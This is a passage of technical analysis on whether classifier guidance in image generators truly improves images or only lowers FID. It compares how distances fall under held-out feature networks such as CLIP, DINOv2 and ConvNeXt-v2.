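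A low ratio can occur without exploitation, because feature spaces differ in how much weight they give to different flaws. Suppose malformed animals account for 80 per cent of the distance in Inception-v3's features but only 20 per cent in another network's, where backgrounds account for the rest. If guidance removes half of the malformed animals' contribution and leaves the backgrounds alone, FID falls by 40 per cent and the other distance by 10 per cent. The ratio is only 0.25, even though the whole improvement is real. Sampling error has a similar effect, because it adds an amount to each distance that better images cannot remove.

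The ratio therefore needs a reference case in which the images undisputedly improved. The best candidate is Yang and colleagues' generator when trained with Inception-v3, SigLIP2 and MAE together. Its distance fell from 1.98 to 0.56 under Inception-v3 and from 23.30 to 9.81 under CLIP. The table compares this version with the one trained with Inception-v3 alone, using three networks that weren't used to train either version.

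| Held-out network | Trained on Inception-v3 alone | Reference case |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-v2 | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| DINOv2 | 0.34 | 0.75 |
| CLIP | 0.13 | 0.81 |

CLIP separates the two cases best and ConvNeXt-v2 worst, as we would expect if ImageNet classifiers share weaknesses. The reference is imperfect. People preferred generators trained on the three networks to the originals, but that study used versions trained for longer than the one used here. SigLIP2's similarity to CLIP probably also raises the reference ratio for CLIP.

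The ratio is also unstable when FID barely changes. For EDM2-XXL, the best classifier-free guidance lowered FID by 5 per cent and the DINOv2 distance by 23 per cent, giving a ratio above 4. A model with a poor unguided FID, such as Dhariwal and Nichol's, avoids this problem.

Stein and colleagues' figures already allow a rough calculation for that model. Classifier guidance lowered its FID by 53 per cent and its DINOv2 distance by 39 per cent. The ratio of the second fall to the first, computed before rounding, is 0.75. That is the same as in the reference case and more than twice the 0.34 of the generator trained on Inception-v3 alone. The match with the reference case is a coincidence, since the generators and their starting points differ. But a ratio this high is hard to reconcile with a gain that exists mainly in Inception-v3's features. It doesn't show that individual images became more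 convincing.
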